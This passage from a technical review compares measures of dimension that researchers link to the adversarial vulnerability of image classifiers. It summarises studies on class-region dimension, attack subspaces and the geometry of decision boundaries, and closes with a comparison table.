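One of the 18 networks also counts against the claim that robustness requires low-dimensional regions. Its robust accuracy is 43 per cent, yet its participation ratios run from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog". Nobody trained the networks to reduce this dimension, so the comparison cannot show whether reducing it would make them more robust.

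### An earlier measurement with the opposite sign

Two of the three researchers, Fort and Ganguli, had measured similar regions before. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) concluded that better and more robust networks have higher-dimensional regions.

They used the fact that two flat surfaces in a D-dimensional space generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, for example, a random line almost always meets a plane but almost never meets another line. They took a random flat slice through a training image of another class, searched it for an image that the network confidently assigns to the target class, and recorded how many dimensions the slice needed for the search to succeed. Subtracting this number from D gives the effective dimension of the target class's region. For a small CIFAR-10 network,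 this dimension was above 3,000 for every class.

For a curved region, the mathematics behind the method replaces dimension with the square of the Gaussian width, which measures how much of the view from the starting image the region fills. Fort and colleagues prefer this to the linear-algebra definition, under which moving one point slightly can change the dimension of a whole set. But this measure depends on the region's size and its distance from the starting image. The ball of radius 1 from the ellipsoid example, seen from a typical distance of 22.6, has an effective dimension of about 6, whereas its participation ratio and true dimension are both 3,072.

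The 2022 study used a different measure and examined robustness to corrupted data rather than to adversarial perturbations. Both results can therefore be correct, but neither supports a general rule relating the dimension of a network's regions to its robustness.

### The number of directions open to the attacker

Fort and colleagues put no limit on how far the search could move within a slice. With such a limit, the slice becomes an attack subspace, the set of directions in which an attacker may change the input. For example, an attacker may control only some of a system's sensors.

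Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, attacked image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet within random subspaces. With m for the number of directions available and ε for the permitted size of the perturbation, the success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity:

- for ℓ2 attacks, ε·√(m/D)
- for ℓ∞ attacks, ε·m/D

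An attacker who can change only a tenth of the pixel values therefore needs an ℓ2 perturbation about 3.2 times as long, or an ℓ∞ perturbation ten times as large, as one who can change them all to reach the same success rate. The success rate generally dropped sharply only when m fell below about 10 per cent of D.

A linear classifier with weight vector w follows the same rule. The length of its shortest ℓ2 attack within a subspace is the classifier's score divided by the length of the part of w that lies in the subspace. In a random m-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional input space, that part is about √(m/D) times as long as w. Godfrey and colleagues take the close fit as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly near each input. The rule does not include LID or any other property of the data's geometry.

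Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for two-class networks whose gradient changes slowly. They define an input's margin as the network's score divided by the length of its gradient. If the gradient's projection onto the subspace is at least α times as long as the gradient for most inputs, an attacker limited to perturbations of length ε can fool the network on roughly the inputs whose margin is below α·ε. For a random subspace, α is again about √(m/D). They cite an attack on ImageNet classifiers that changes as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeds more than 98.6 per cent of the time. Its α is about 0.1, so an attack can succeed even when the projection is only a tenth as long as the gradient.

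An attacker can do better by choosing the subspace. Gradients at different inputs often share a few dominant directions, so a subspace built from these can have a large α with very few dimensions. In the extreme case, the subspace is a single direction, and one perturbation along it fools the network on many inputs. Dohmatob and colleagues tested this by computing the dominant gradient direction from 1,000 examples and adding perturbations in that direction to separate test inputs. The share of inputs that fooled the network rose quickly with the perturbation's length.

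### Boundaries close in many directions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) asked in how many perpendicular directions the decision boundary lies close to an input. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to 50 directions. The table shows how often two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard and one with adversarial training, remained correct on images perturbed by a given ℓ2 length along only the first or only the tenth of these directions.

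| Length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

The standard network is almost as vulnerable in the tenth direction the search found as in the first. The search found 50 directions for every image and stopped there only to save computing time. In random directions between these 50, the boundary was usually close as well, and the distance to it grew slowly as the researchers added dimensions. But they counted only boundary points within the permitted range of pixel values. In some subspaces this left out up to 60 per cent of the sampled directions for the standard network and 40 per cent for the adversarially trained one, so the boundary is not close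 in every direction.

In a linear network with ten classes, only nine independent directions affect the differences between scores, so the search should find no more than nine. Finding 50 suggests that the boundaries curve, unless the search often missed the shortest perturbation and left part of it for later directions. On MNIST, the method found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95 per cent of the images.

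Paiton and colleagues use their measurements to reject the ideas that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary, because neither would put the boundary close to the input throughout a large subspace. They also criticise earlier counts of adversarial directions because some methods clip pixel values to the permitted range, which changes the angles between perturbations. When they applied this clipping to 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions remained exactly perpendicular.

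They mention the LID theory in one sentence, which says that their findings "align with studies on adversarial robustness and input dimensionality" and cites Amsaleg and colleagues and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. This is weak support, because they did not estimate the LID of any image, and the two cited theories differ on whether the data or the network is responsible. Their CIFAR-10 networks were easier to fool than their MNIST networks, but CIFAR-10 images have both more pixel values and a higher LID, so either could explain the difference.

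One of their main findings limits what the LID of the images can explain. The training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or the accuracy did. Perturbations of length 0.5 in the first direction fooled the standard network on every image, but the adversarially trained network still classified about two-thirds of the images correctly. The photographs, and therefore their LID in pixel space, were the same for both networks.

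### Comparison of the quantities

The table lists the quantities that researchers have called dimension, or linked to it, when explaining adversarial vulnerability.

| Quantity | Where researchers measure it | Predicted effect of a higher value | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID of the data | Around one data point, in pixel or feature space | A smaller relative move changes neighbour ranks | Proof for ranks by Amsaleg and colleagues, with Furon's correction; no direct test on attacked networks |
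| Ambient dimension | Number of input values | Less change per pixel fools the network | Experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues; cause still open |
| Gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension | Data set as a whole | Off-manifold attacks get easier | Upper bounds for two-layer networks, simulations and padded digits, all by Haldar and colleagues |
| Participation ratio of a class region | Images that a sampler reaches from noise | Lower robust accuracy | Correlation across 18 networks in Salvatore and colleagues; noise alone gives almost the highest value |
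| Effective dimension of a class region | Random slices through a training image | Greater robustness to corrupted data | Comparison of networks by Fort and colleagues |
| Dimension of the attack subspace | Directions the attacker may use | Shorter perturbations succeed | Experiments by Godfrey and colleagues; bounds by Dohmatob and colleagues |
| Number of perpendicular directions with a nearby boundary | Around one test image | The attacker has more ways to change the label | At least 50 for CIFAR-10 images in Paiton and colleagues |
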